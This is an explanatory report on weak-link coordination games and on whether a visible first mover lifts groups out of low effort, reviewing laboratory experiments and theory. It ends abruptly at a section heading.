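# First movers in weak-link games: can one visible high-effort player lift a group out of low effort?

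## What is a weak-link game, and why do groups get stuck at low effort?

In a weak-link game, each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. High effort is therefore worthwhile only if every player makes it, and in laboratory experiments, groups of four or more usually fall to the lowest effort level. This report examines whether one player who visibly goes first can prevent or reverse that decline. The answer also matters outside the laboratory, because people sometimes describe restraint by AI developers as a weak-link game, in which one careless company undoes everyone else's care.

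The idea goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), he imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build along their own stretch of coast. If the weakest dike breaks, the sea floods everyone. Hirshleifer was studying public goods, which everybody in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually taken the amount of such a good to be the sum of what people put in, but on Anarchia it is the smallest amount anyone puts in. A convoy works the same way, because it sails at the speed of its slowest ship. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) gives the example of a book of contributed chapters, which has to wait for its slowest author.

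The island is an imperfect example of a weak-link game. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a citizen can build a dike all the way round their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island with two owners, this takes 50% more wall than protecting only their stretch of coast, and it keeps the citizen dry whatever the neighbour does. Before calling a real situation a weak-link game, it is worth checking that the players can't protect themselves alone.

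The simplest weak-link game, the stag hunt, has two actions, one risky and one safe. It is named after an example Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave in 1755, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them do their part, but any one of them can go after rabbits alone. In Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, each hunter chooses effort 1 or 2 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If two hunters both choose 2, each receives 2. A hunter who chooses 1 receives 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses 2 while the other chooses 1 receives nothing.

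### Payoffs and equilibria

With more than two levels of effort, the general form is:

payoff = a + b × (group minimum) − c × (own effort), with b greater than c and c greater than zero

The group minimum is the lowest effort anyone chose in that round. The constant a only shifts all payoffs up or down. Each player gains b when the group minimum rises by one, and loses c for each extra unit of their own effort. Much depends on the benefit-cost ratio, b/c.

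Suppose everyone chooses the same effort, say 4. A player who moves up to 5 pays an extra c and gains nothing, since the group minimum stays at 4. Moving down to 3 saves c but lowers the minimum, so the player loses b, which is larger than c. No player can gain by changing only their own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for every common effort level, and Goeree and Holt (2005) note in *An experimental study of costly coordination* that it does not depend on the number of players.

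All these equilibria are stable in that sense, but each step up to a higher-effort equilibrium adds b − c to everyone's payoff, so all the players prefer the one with the highest effort. When a group settles at low effort anyway, economists call this coordination failure.

The standard payoffs come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players choose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earn, in dollars, 0.6 + 0.2 × (group minimum) − 0.1 × (own effort). Three of the seven choices are enough to see the problem:

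| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns 1.30 if everyone else does the same, but 0.10 if even one other player chooses 1. If the lowest choice among the others is 4, a player who chose 7 earns 0.70, the same as for choosing 1. The equilibrium that is best for everyone, in which all players choose 7, is also the one in which each player has the most to lose if someone else chooses a lower number.

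A weak-link game differs from the linear public good game, the standard laboratory model of free-riding, in which every contribution adds to a shared return but each player earns most by giving nothing. Suppose there are four players, and each dollar contributed pays each of them 40 cents. The group gains $1.60 from the dollar, but the contributor gets back only 40 cents and so loses 60 cents. This is true however much the other three give, so a selfish player always free-rides. In a weak-link game, a selfish player wants to match the lowest effort among the others. If the others are at 7, the selfish choice is 7, because a player who chose less would lower the group's minimum and, with it, the benefit they hoped to get from the others' effort.

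For this reason Hirshleifer expected people to do rather well in weak-link games. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with two players in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as they had predicted, that people free-rode least when the lowest contribution determined the outcome. According to Cartwright and colleagues, Hirshleifer's expectation also holds up well with three players but fails with more.

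### What happens in the laboratory

The experiment that showed the breakdown most clearly also gave the field its payoffs. Van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University play the game above for ten rounds. The students could not communicate, and after each round they learned the group minimum but usually nothing else about what the others had chosen. They had a financial incentive to choose well, since a student could earn from about $6 to about $35 in a typical two-hour session.

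First-round choices varied widely. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the students had dropped to effort 1, which was the most common choice in every session.

The next stage makes it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the game. The experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never hurt, and 84 percent of the students chose 7 straight away. By the fifth round, 96 percent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were at effort 1 within five rounds, a faster fall than the first. Several rounds of almost unanimous 7s had not helped the group keep effort high. One should not read too much into this, though, since seeing someone choose 7 when it is free doesn't tell the other players what that person will choose when it has a cost.

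Some of the students then played the same game in pairs. When the pairs stayed together (fixed matching), 90 percent of the students reached effort 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just been through two collapses. When the experimenters drew new pairs every round (random matching), choices showed no clear trend. So a small group is not enough by itself. A player with a fixed partner can risk losing a little money early in the hope of better rounds later, and Crawford thinks the fixed pairs were the only players in the experiment who had that aim. Everyone else seems to have used past rounds only to guess what the others would do next.

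In a few sessions, the experimenters announced every player's choice after the round, while in the others they announced only the minimum. This appears to have made little difference. The students saw the choices too late to respond within the round, and a visible first mover might help by letting them see one choice before making their own.

Later experiments covered the group sizes in between. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer ran groups of three and six in 1994 and published further results for pairs and groups of three in 2000. Gérard Cachon and Camerer ran groups of nine in 1996. In all of these experiments, players chose efforts from 1 to 7, and the averages below are for the final round.

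| Players in the group | Average final-round effort | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.39 | van Huyck and colleagues |
| 2 | 6.85 | Camerer and Knez, 2000 |
| 3 | 4.05 | Knez and Camerer, 1994 |
| 3 | 3.48 | Camerer and Knez, 2000 |
| 6 | 1.52 | Knez and Camerer, 1994 |
| 9 | 2.06 | Cachon and Camerer, 1996 |
| 14–16 | 1.74 | van Huyck and colleagues |

Nearly all of the drop in effort occurs as groups grow from two players to six, when effort is already near its lowest level. The small rise from six to nine players compares different experiments and probably means nothing. Adding the third player lowers effort the most. Knez and Camerer's explanation is that two players need only think about what each expects of the other, whereas with three, each must also think about what the other two expect of each other.

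### Why numbers matter so much

The students in these experiments knew the rules and the payoffs but not what the others would choose, which economists call strategic uncertainty. This uncertainty makes high effort riskier in larger groups. Raising effort by one step costs c for certain and earns b only if all the others choose at least that level. The step is worth taking if the probability that they all do is greater than c/b, which is one half under the standard payoffs. Suppose each of the others is independently 80 percent likely to choose high effort. With one partner, the probability is 80 percent, well above one half. With three others, the chance that all of them choose high effort is 51 percent, which is barely enough, and with fifteen it is under 4 percent. In a group of sixteen, each of the others would have to be more than 95 percent likely to choose high effort before it made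 sense to join them.

The players can all work this out about one another, at least roughly. Someone who trusts the others' good sense may still suspect that they doubt one another, and in a large group a little of this suspicion is enough to make low effort a reasonable choice. When players choose low effort for this reason, they bring about the outcome they feared.

Crawford explains why the movement is so one-sided. When a whole population plays a single game together, high effort lasts only if everyone chooses it, because once one person drops to effort 1, effort 1 becomes the best reply for everyone else. When everyone is at low effort, a lone player who goes up to 7 changes nobody's best reply and loses money. High effort is easier to sustain in randomly drawn pairs, because one low-effort player affects only one pair. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, high effort remains the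 better choice as long as more than half of the population chooses it.

If this is right, effort should not slide down when no single person can lower the group's result. In a companion experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid groups of nine according to the median effort, the middle one of the nine. Each group stayed at its first-round median, whether high or low. Effort did not steadily decline as it had in the weak-link game, though the comparison is not entirely clean because the median game also penalised players for being far from the median.

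Larger groups also cooperate less in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where the incentives are worse because a player always does better in the short run by defecting. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found this even though they kept the main payoffs the same for all group sizes. They too attribute it to strategic uncertainty.

### A rule for predicting high or low effort

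Nash equilibrium doesn't predict which effort level a particular group with particular payoffs will settle on, because any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Most refinements of Nash equilibrium don't rule out any of these equilibria either. Payoff dominance, a well-known principle, selects the equilibrium that is best for everybody, but large groups abandon that equilibrium.

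Goeree and Holt use a rule that takes account of both the cost of effort and the number of players. It rests on what mathematicians call a potential: one function of everybody's choices which, whenever a single player changes effort, changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For n players in a weak-link game it is

V = b × (group minimum) − c × (sum of all efforts)

and if everyone chooses the same effort e, the sum is n × e, so that

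V = (b − n × c) × e.

V is then largest at the highest effort if n is less than b/c, and at the lowest effort if n is more than b/c. The rule is to expect the equilibrium where V is largest, because players who keep adjusting towards higher payoffs, with some random error, tend to end up near it.

This condition is much stricter than common interest, which only requires b to be greater than c for everyone to gain when all choose high effort. The potential rule selects high effort only when one player's gain from a higher minimum exceeds the whole group's effort costs, so four players need a benefit-cost ratio above 4. The standard payoffs have a ratio of 2, which is borderline for pairs and too low for any larger group.

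The 1990 results fit this rule reasonably well. Large groups fell to low effort when effort was costly and rose to the highest level when it was free, while the randomly matched pairs, which were on the borderline, showed no clear trend. But nearly all the fixed pairs reached 7, even though they had the same ratio of 2 as the random pairs. The rule doesn't account for what people do to influence a partner they will meet again.

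Those games were either at the extremes or right on the line, so Goeree and Holt ran some in between. They matched students in random pairs for ten rounds. Each student chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own. A unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in three sessions, for a ratio of 4, and three quarters of a cent in three others, for a ratio of about 1.3. The rule selects high effort in the first case and low effort in the second. In the first round, average effort was near the middle of the range at both costs. By the fifth round the averages had clearly diverged, and over the last three rounds effort averaged 159 at the lower cost and 126 at the higher one. Effort in groups of three diverged in the same way, at costs of a tenth of a cent and half a cent, though there was only one session of twelve students at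 each cost.

The pairs did not reach the ends of the range, as the rule alone predicts, and showed no sign of reaching them in two longer sessions. Goeree and Holt therefore add errors to the model, with errors less likely the more money they lose the player. With the size of the errors fitted to the pairs' data, the model gives averages of 154 and 126, which match those same data well. The groups of three are a fairer test, and their results were mixed. The session with a high cost of effort ended close to the model's figure of 129, but the session with a low cost rose above the predicted 154 and stayed at the top of the range.

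Groups of four are a harder test of the rule. In *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, Myung and Romero (2013) had 60 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play five blocks of fifteen rounds. Groups stayed fixed within each block, and both groups and costs changed between blocks. They set b at 1,000 and tried five values of c. The last column below covers only the third to fifth blocks, when the students had some experience.

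| Cost of effort (c) | b/c | Average effort, last five rounds | Experienced students only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.92 | 4.49 |
| 500 | 2 | 4.46 | 3.51 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 950 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 990 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Effort falls as its cost rises, as expected, but it doesn't collapse where the rule predicts. For four players, the rule puts the break at a ratio of 4, between the first two rows. The students' effort collapsed between the second and third. Even at a ratio of 20, where effort was almost free, the average was well short of 7. Myung and Romero's tests also overstate the statistical significance, because they count each student in each block as a separate observation although four students share one group minimum. Each average comes from only about fifteen groups. This hardly matters for the large drop from 4.46 to 1.19, but it does matter for the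 much smaller difference between the first two rows.

At least in fixed groups, the potential rule predicts the direction of the effect fairly well, but it is poor at predicting exactly where the break falls. The row with a ratio of 2 matters because the standard payoffs, under which larger groups reliably collapse, have the same ratio. Average effort in that row was 4.46, but efforts stayed widely spread, and in the last five rounds 87 percent of choices were best replies to what the rest of the group was doing. Most groups of four had therefore probably settled on a common effort level, some high and others at the bottom, even though they all had the same payoffs and number of players.

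## Why might a visible first move help, and when should it pay?

With two players, having one go first should lead both to choose the highest effort. Suppose one player in the standard game, with efforts from 1 to 7, chooses 7, and the other sees this before choosing. The follower earns $1.30 by matching, $1.20 by choosing 6, and ten cents less for each further step down. A follower who wants to earn as much as possible will match any first move. A first mover who realizes this will choose 7, because they can expect $1.30 from it and only $0.70 from choosing 1.

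In backward induction, game theorists work out the last player's best choice first, then the choice before it. This leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan is a best reply at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. All seven common effort levels are equilibria when two players choose at the same time, but only level 7 remains when one of them visibly goes first, although the payoffs are the same. Harrison and Hirshleifer had their players choose in sequence, which may partly explain why their results were so close to the theory.

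The argument extends to any number of players if they choose one at a time and each sees all the earlier choices. In a group of four, the last player matches the lowest of the three efforts already made. The third player knows this and can safely match the lower of the first two, and the second can safely match the first, so the first player chooses 7. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) applies the same logic to technical standards. It shows that an industry doesn't get trapped in an inferior standard when a better one is available if firms have complete information and identical preferences, but that it can if information is incomplete.

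In a long sequence, though, every player except the last takes a risk. The first relies on all the others to reason correctly and care about the money, and a single exception is enough to waste the effort of everyone who moved earlier.

The backward-induction argument also requires that later players see the earlier choices, so that they can match them. It therefore does not apply to an experiment by Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer and Marc Knez, although Cartwright and colleagues apply it there. Groups of three chose in a fixed order, but the description by Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, makes clear that the later players could not see what the earlier ones had done.

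### One first mover, several followers

In the main experiments, one player chooses first and all the others then choose at the same time, which changes the theory a good deal. Suppose the first mover chooses 7 and there are three followers. Each follower knows about the 7 but not what the other two will do. The best reply is 7 if the other two choose 7, and 1 if either of them chooses 1. The followers are therefore still playing a weak-link game among themselves, with one player fewer and the same seven equilibria.

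If the first mover chooses 4 instead, the followers have four equilibria, since none of them can gain by going above 4. The first move therefore limits how high the group minimum can be, but the first mover can't guarantee a high minimum without the followers.

With two or more followers, backward induction no longer gives a single answer, because the first mover's best choice depends on which equilibrium the followers will play. The first mover should choose 7 if the followers will match whatever they see, but 1 if they will all choose 1 regardless. Both patterns are subgame-perfect. A lone follower who answered a 7 with a 1 would earn 60 cents less than by matching it, but when there are several followers, each can sensibly choose 1 if they expect another to do so.

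Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, find the same difficulty in a related game. Players who make no effort get zero, and those who make the effort get θ + (share of the other players who make it) − 1, where θ measures how favourable conditions are. With two followers and θ between 0 and 1/2, everyone making the effort and nobody making it are both subgame-perfect equilibria. This game is easier for a first mover than a weak-link game, because payoffs depend on how many players make the effort and not on the minimum. If θ is above 1/2, one visible move is enough, because a follower who has seen it gains by joining even if the other follower stays out. This can never happen in a weak-link game with several followers, even if effort lowers a player's payoff only slightly, because one low choice removes the benefit of everyone else's effort.

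Kyriazis and Lou mainly study the case where the first mover knows θ and the followers have only private hints about it. If the hints are vague, the followers rely on the first move, and everyone makes the effort when they should. If the hints are precise, each follower worries about what the others have seen and will do. A first mover who foresees this may hold back even when effort by everyone would be best for all. In weak-link experiments, the players all know the payoffs exactly, so they can't learn from a first move whether high effort is worthwhile. The move can only change what they expect of one another.

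### What changes for a follower

Cartwright and colleagues built a simple model of how this might work. When four players choose simultaneously, each has to guess what three others will do, while a follower who has seen the first move has to guess about only two. Under the standard payoffs, high effort is worthwhile if the probability that all the others choose it is at least one half. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is 75 percent likely to choose 7, independently of the rest. The probability that all three do so is 42 percent, which is too low, but the probability that two both do is 56 percent. Seeing the first mover choose 7 would then be enough to make this player choose 7 as well, even if their beliefs about the other two stayed the same.

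The first move may also change that opinion. All the followers see the same 7, and each knows that the others have seen it, so it can serve as a focal point, a choice that people expect one another to make because it stands out. Followers may also take it as a signal that high effort is a good idea, or want to reward the first mover for taking a risk. If these effects raised the 75 percent to 90, the probability that both of the other followers choose 7 would rise to 81 percent.

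The model assumes that followers at least take the reduced uncertainty into account, and that seeing the first move doesn't make them more pessimistic about reaching any effort level up to it. A follower's choice then depends on what they would have chosen in a group with one fewer player where everyone chooses at once. If the first mover chooses more than that, the follower chooses at least that amount, and possibly more. If the first mover chooses less, the follower matches it, so someone who would have chosen 5 chooses 3 after a first move of 3.

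The prediction is weaker for the first mover. They should choose at least as much effort as they would in the simultaneous game, provided they expect followers to respond to the choice itself and not to who made it. But they still have to guess what three other people will do, as in the simultaneous game, while each follower now has to guess about only two. High effort benefits the first mover only if it influences the followers strongly enough, and the model doesn't guarantee that it will.

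We can tell the two effects apart by comparing followers in a group of four with players in a group of three who all move at once. If a first move only removes one unknown, the followers should behave much like the players in the group of three. If they choose higher efforts, the first move must also be changing their expectations.

The model also helps predict who would volunteer to go first. Cartwright and colleagues give the example of a player who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the others would all match a first move of 7, but a 90 percent chance that anyone else who went first would choose 1. This player expects at least $1.18 from leading and at most $0.76 from following. Someone who trusts the others to lead well has less reason to volunteer, because a follower takes less risk and gets the same reward as the first mover if all goes well. If a group leaves the role to volunteers,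 some of its most trusting members may therefore not lead.

In the model in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2017), the group minimum cannot be lower with a first mover than without one, as long as players expect a higher first move to bring higher choices from the followers. An earlier working paper of the same title (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Players choose efforts of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earn 200 + 6 × (group minimum) − 5 × (own effort) points. One player would choose 20 in the simultaneous game. As first mover, this player thinks the followers are 90 percent likely to match a 20 but 99 percent likely to match a 10, and that they will choose 0 if they don't match. The expected payoff is 208 points from choosing 20 and 209.4 from choosing 10, so the player chooses a lower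 effort than in the simultaneous game.

### Deeds and cheap talk

Moving first with high effort lowers a player's payoff if nobody follows, so a player might prefer just to suggest high effort. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. Theorists have long disagreed about whether it should work even in a stag hunt, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) set out to test this. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in one version of the game, players learn nothing about what they will do from an agreement to take the risky action. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would lead to the better outcome anyway.

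The payoffs in one of Li's experiments illustrate Aumann's point. Two players earn 0.9 yuan each if both take the risky action and 0.3 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets nothing and the other gets 0.6. Someone who intends to play safe would still like the other to take the risk, because 0.6 is better than 0.3. They would therefore promise to take the risk whatever they intended, so the other player learns nothing from the promise.

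In a weak-link game, a player who chooses the lowest effort earns the same whatever the others do, and so has no reason to mislead them. A player who plans a middle level of effort may have a reason. Someone who intends to choose 4 wants the others to choose at least 4, and suggesting 7 may be the best way to get them to do so. Dong and colleagues point out that the best suggestion is the highest one, whatever the person making it intends to do.

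They give two reasons to expect followers to respond more to a first move than to a suggestion. In a group of four, a follower who has seen the first move faces two unknown choices, compared with three after a suggestion. The first move is probably also a stronger focal point, since the first mover cannot go back on it. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment with two-player games that included a stag hunt, provides some indirect support. It reports that observing actions was more effective than cheap talk in games where players had no good reason to believe the talk. However, the observed actions came from earlier rounds and were not first moves in the same round.

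A group may still end up with a lower minimum when its leader acts than when its leader only talks. Suppose followers choose 3 if the leader suggests or chooses 7, and choose 1 if the leader suggests or chooses anything lower. Under the standard payoffs, a first mover who chose 7 would earn $0.50, less than the safe $0.70 from choosing 1, so a first mover who expected this would choose 1. A leader who only had to talk could suggest 7, then choose 3 and earn $0.90. The group minimum would be 3 with cheap talk and 1 with a first mover. The example is invented, but it shows why Dong and colleagues make no firm prediction about which kind of leadership does better.

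### The potential rule for followers

The potential rule from the previous section selects high effort in a simultaneous game only if the number of players is below b/c. Once the first mover has chosen, only the followers' efforts are still open, so one can apply the same rule to them alone. This is a deduction from the rule and not something Goeree and Holt tested. With m followers who all choose the same effort e, no higher than the first mover's, the potential is

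V = (b − m × c) × e.

The first mover's own cost is the same whatever the followers do, so it doesn't affect which of their choices makes V largest. If m is less than b/c, V is largest when the followers match the first mover, and if m is more than b/c, V is largest when they choose the lowest effort.

With a single follower, b/c must be above 1, which is true of every weak-link game, so the rule agrees with backward induction. In a group of four, a first mover lowers the threshold for b/c from 4 to 3. The standard payoffs have a ratio of 2, which is borderline for two followers and too low for three. The payoffs that Dong and colleagues used have a ratio of 1.2, which is enough for only one follower. With three followers, the rule therefore selects the lowest effort under both payoff schedules, even if the first mover has chosen the highest.

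This prediction may be wrong, because the potential depends only on payoffs and the number of followers and leaves out any focal-point effect. The rule also put the break in the wrong place for Myung and Romero's groups of four. The prediction is more useful as a benchmark, because if three followers reach high effort at a ratio of 2 or 1.2, something other than the removal of one unknown is probably helping them.

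### When does leading break even?

Suppose each follower chooses either the highest effort, 7, or the lowest, 1. Under the standard payoffs, a first mover who chooses 7 instead of the safe 1 gains 60 cents if all three followers match and loses 60 cents if any of them does not. The first mover therefore breaks even if the chance that all three match is one half. If the followers decide independently, each has to be about 79 percent likely to match, since 0.79³ is roughly one half.

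The other schedule is much harsher. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper introduced it in 2006 to produce coordination failure in groups of only four. The first mover can take a certain 200 points, or choose 40 and either gain another 40 points or lose all 200. For the gamble to be worthwhile on average, the chance that all three followers match must now be at least 5/6, or about 94 percent for each.

| | Efforts 1 to 7 | Efforts 0 to 40 |
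|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio | 2 | 1.2 |
| Payoff from lowest effort | $0.70 | 200 points |
| Highest effort, everyone matches | $1.30 | 240 points |
| Highest effort, someone chooses the lowest | $0.10 | 0 points |
| Chance needed that all the others match | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Needed from each of three followers, for the first mover | 79% | 94% |
| Needed from each of the other two, for a follower | 71% | 91% |

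As in the simultaneous game, the chance needed is c/b. The last row is lower because a follower needs the same overall chance as the first mover but depends on only two undecided people. Between the values in the two rows, following pays but leading doesn't. Suppose each follower is 75 percent likely to match a 7 under the standard payoffs. A follower who matches earns about 78 cents on average, more than the safe 70, but a first mover who chooses 7 earns only about 61. A selfish first mover would therefore choose 1, and followers willing to match a 7 wouldn't get the chance.

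A first mover who chooses a more modest effort still needs the same chance that everyone will match it. Under the harsher payoffs, a first mover who chooses 10 gains 10 points if everyone matches and loses 50 if someone chooses 0, so breaking even again requires a 5/6 chance that everyone matches. The smaller step only reduces the possible gain and loss, unless followers are more likely to match it.

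Real followers may also raise their effort without fully matching the first mover. Cartwright and colleagues note that under the standard payoffs, a first mover who chooses 7 earns at least the safe $0.70 as long as no follower goes below 4. Under the harsher payoffs, a first mover who chooses 40 earns less than the safe 200 points if any follower chooses less. Even if the lowest follower chooses 30, the first mover gets only 180.

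Assuming that followers decide independently probably makes leading look harder than it is. A focal point that works influences all of them at once, so their choices should tend to be correlated. In the extreme case where either all three match the leader or none do, each needs to be only 50 percent likely to match for leading to be worthwhile under the standard payoffs, and 83 percent under the harsher ones.

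Repetition matters more. Suppose the group stays together for ten rounds and would otherwise remain at the lowest effort. The first mover tries the highest effort once. If everyone matches, they keep doing so for all ten rounds, and if not, the first mover goes back to the lowest effort. Under the standard payoffs, the first mover now stands to gain $6.00 and lose only 60 cents, so a 1 in 11 chance that everyone matches is enough, or about 45 percent for each follower. Under the harsher payoffs, the first mover stands to gain 400 points and lose 200, so the chance needed falls to 1 in 3, or about 69 percent for each follower. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a group that reaches high effort stays there.

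Even so, a patient first mover in a fixed group has good reason to try high effort at least once, especially under the standard payoffs. Patience doesn't help if one of the three followers will choose the lowest effort whatever the first mover does, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the lowest effort is then the rational choice for everyone else too.

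## What happened when one player in a new group of four moved first?

Cartwright and colleagues tested their model at the University of Kent in 2009, with 108 participants and the standard payoffs. A visible first mover stopped effort from declining and helped some groups recover from low effort, but most groups still earned far less than they could have.

### The design

The experiment compared four versions of the game. In two, everyone chose at the same time, in groups of three or of four. In the other two, groups of four had a first mover. The computer picked this player at random in one version, and in the other the role went to whoever entered a number first. The three followers saw the first mover's number and then chose simultaneously. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, but the first mover was chosen again each round.

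Ninety-six people, in six sessions of 16, played all three four-player versions, which produced 24 groups for each version. Every session used a different order, and participants moved to new groups between games. Another 12 people, all in one session, played the three-player game three times, which produced 12 groups. The groups of four are not fully independent, because the same 96 people played all three versions. The three-player benchmark is weaker still, because all its groups came from the same 12 people in a single session.

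After each round, players learned only their own earnings and the group minimum. Cartwright and colleagues call this a relatively tough test, because in some earlier experiments groups coordinated better when they could see everyone's choices. A follower who matched the first mover's 7 while someone else chose 1 could not show the others that they had done so. The instructions also used the phrase "the person choosing first" instead of "leader".

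The experimenters expected groups with a first mover to do better than simultaneous groups of four, and even better than simultaneous groups of three. They also expected volunteers to do better than first movers picked at random. Only the first expectation was correct.

### Effort over ten rounds

In round 1, players chose similar effort levels in all four versions. Simultaneous groups of four averaged 4.2 and groups of three 4.3. In *Leadership in a Weak-Link Game*, the working paper that preceded the article, Gillet, Cartwright and Van Vugt (2009) concluded that a first mover has no effect on how people behave at the start.

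Payoffs already differed in round 1, when players earned an average of 0.55 in simultaneous groups of four, 0.61 in groups with a random first mover and 0.68 in groups with a volunteer. If average effort was about the same, the groups with a first mover must have had a higher minimum, by roughly 0.3 to 0.65 of a step. Followers probably moved towards the number they had seen, choosing lower effort after a low first move and higher effort after a high one. This would have left average effort about the same but wasted less of it.

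Average effort then fell by about 0.15 per round in groups of four that moved simultaneously. In groups with a first mover, average effort showed no trend and the group minimum rose by about 0.1 per round, although the evidence of a rise was weaker when the first mover was a volunteer. By round 10, players in groups with a first mover chose clearly higher efforts than those in simultaneous groups of four, and about the same as those in groups of three.

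| Version | Payoff, round 1 | Payoff, round 10 | Payoff, all rounds | Average group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, simultaneous | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| Four players, random first mover | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| Four players, volunteer first mover | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Three players, simultaneous | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 3.5 |

The last column follows from the average efforts and payoffs in the article. Groups of four that chose simultaneously earned slightly less than the 0.70 they would have got if everyone had always chosen 1. By round 10, groups with a first mover were getting about a quarter of the possible gain from 0.70 to 1.30. They had nearly caught up with the groups of three, which were getting only about a third.

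### How followers answered a first move of 7

Over all ten rounds, followers who saw a first move of 7 chose 5.48 on average, while players in simultaneous groups of four chose 3.01. This comparison overstates the first mover's effect, because first movers are more likely to choose 7 in a group that is already doing well, and its members might have chosen high effort anyway. Cartwright and colleagues therefore also report the averages for round 1 alone, and for round 1 of the first game in each session.

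| Average effort | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 1 of the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, simultaneous | 3.01 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Three players, simultaneous | 4.23 | 4.33 | 3.50 |
| Followers after a random first mover's 7 | 5.24 | 4.81 | 4.40 |
| Followers after a volunteer's 7 | 5.70 | 5.71 | 5.50 |
| Followers after any 7 | 5.48 | 5.17 | 4.78 |

In round 1, when groups have no history, the gap between followers who saw a 7 and players in simultaneous groups of four is 0.9 steps rather than 2.5. A first mover's influence could build up over several rounds and explain some of the larger gap, but these averages can't separate that influence from selection.

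Even the round 1 comparison could be biased, because players in the second and third games had already played in earlier groups in the same session. If those groups had gone well, first movers could have been more likely to choose 7 and followers more willing to follow. The first game avoids this problem, but the comparison there is based on only 18 followers of six first movers. These followers averaged 0.75 of a step more than players in simultaneous groups of four, and the statistical evidence for a difference is weak.

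Volunteering also affects who the followers are. When the quickest player leads, the followers are the people who held back, and they may differ from the average participant. Choosing the first mover at random removes this problem, but leaves only 12 followers of four first movers in the first game. Those followers averaged 4.40 against 4.03, a difference in the expected direction but from far too few people to settle the question.

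There is better evidence that followers respond to the first move. In round 1, the higher the first mover's effort, the higher the efforts followers chose. Selection is unlikely to explain this, because the first mover had no information about these particular followers. In Cartwright and colleagues' regression, followers chose higher efforts than players in groups of three only if the first move was 6 or 7, and lower efforts if it was below 5.

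It is harder to say whether followers do more than react to having one fewer unknown choice. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that they do, because followers who saw a leader choose 7 chose higher efforts than players in groups of three, even in round 1. That reading is reasonable and would fit the idea of a focal point. But it relies on the twelve people who played the three-player game, whose average effort in the first round was lower than that of players in simultaneous groups of four, the opposite of the usual effect of group size.

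### Recoveries from the bottom

A first mover did little to stop groups from falling to the lowest effort. The minimum fell to 1 at some point in 37 of the 48 groups with a first mover (77%) and in 19 of the 24 simultaneous groups of four (79%). The two kinds of group differed in what happened afterwards.

| Number of groups | Random first mover | Volunteer first mover | Four, simultaneous | Three, simultaneous |
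|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 1 at some point | 20 | 17 | 19 | 5 |
| Later reached at least 4 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Later reached at least 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Later reached 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of 1 in all ten rounds | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Twelve of the 37 groups with a first mover later reached a minimum of 5 or more, and no group without one did. The text of the article's January 2013 proof gives 26 comparison groups, but the table adds up to 24, which fits the other counts better. If the groups of four had been independent, luck alone would have put all twelve recoveries among those with a first mover only about 3 times in 1,000.

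In all twelve, the minimum rose because a first mover chose 6 or 7. Followers responded even right after a bad start. In groups whose minimum was 1 in the first round, followers who saw a 7 in round 2 averaged 4.67, compared with 2.68 for players in simultaneous groups of four with the same start. Only eight first movers chose 7 at that point, but the more promising groups had had little time to diverge from the rest.

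*Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) cites the experiment as evidence that leading by example can raise the odds of escaping a low-effort trap. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts, because a group counts as recovered if it reached 5 in a single later round, whether or not it stayed there.

A minimum of 1 also means something different when there is a first mover. First movers chose 1 in 116 of 480 rounds, which fixed the minimum at 1 however willing the followers were to choose higher. Since the role was open again in the next round, some of these groups may have needed only a different first mover. In a simultaneous group, a minimum of 1 shows that at least one player chose it without seeing anyone else do so, which is probably a worse sign. The recoveries are therefore rather weak evidence about groups whose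 members have played without a first mover for a long time and given up on one another.

### Were the first movers to blame?

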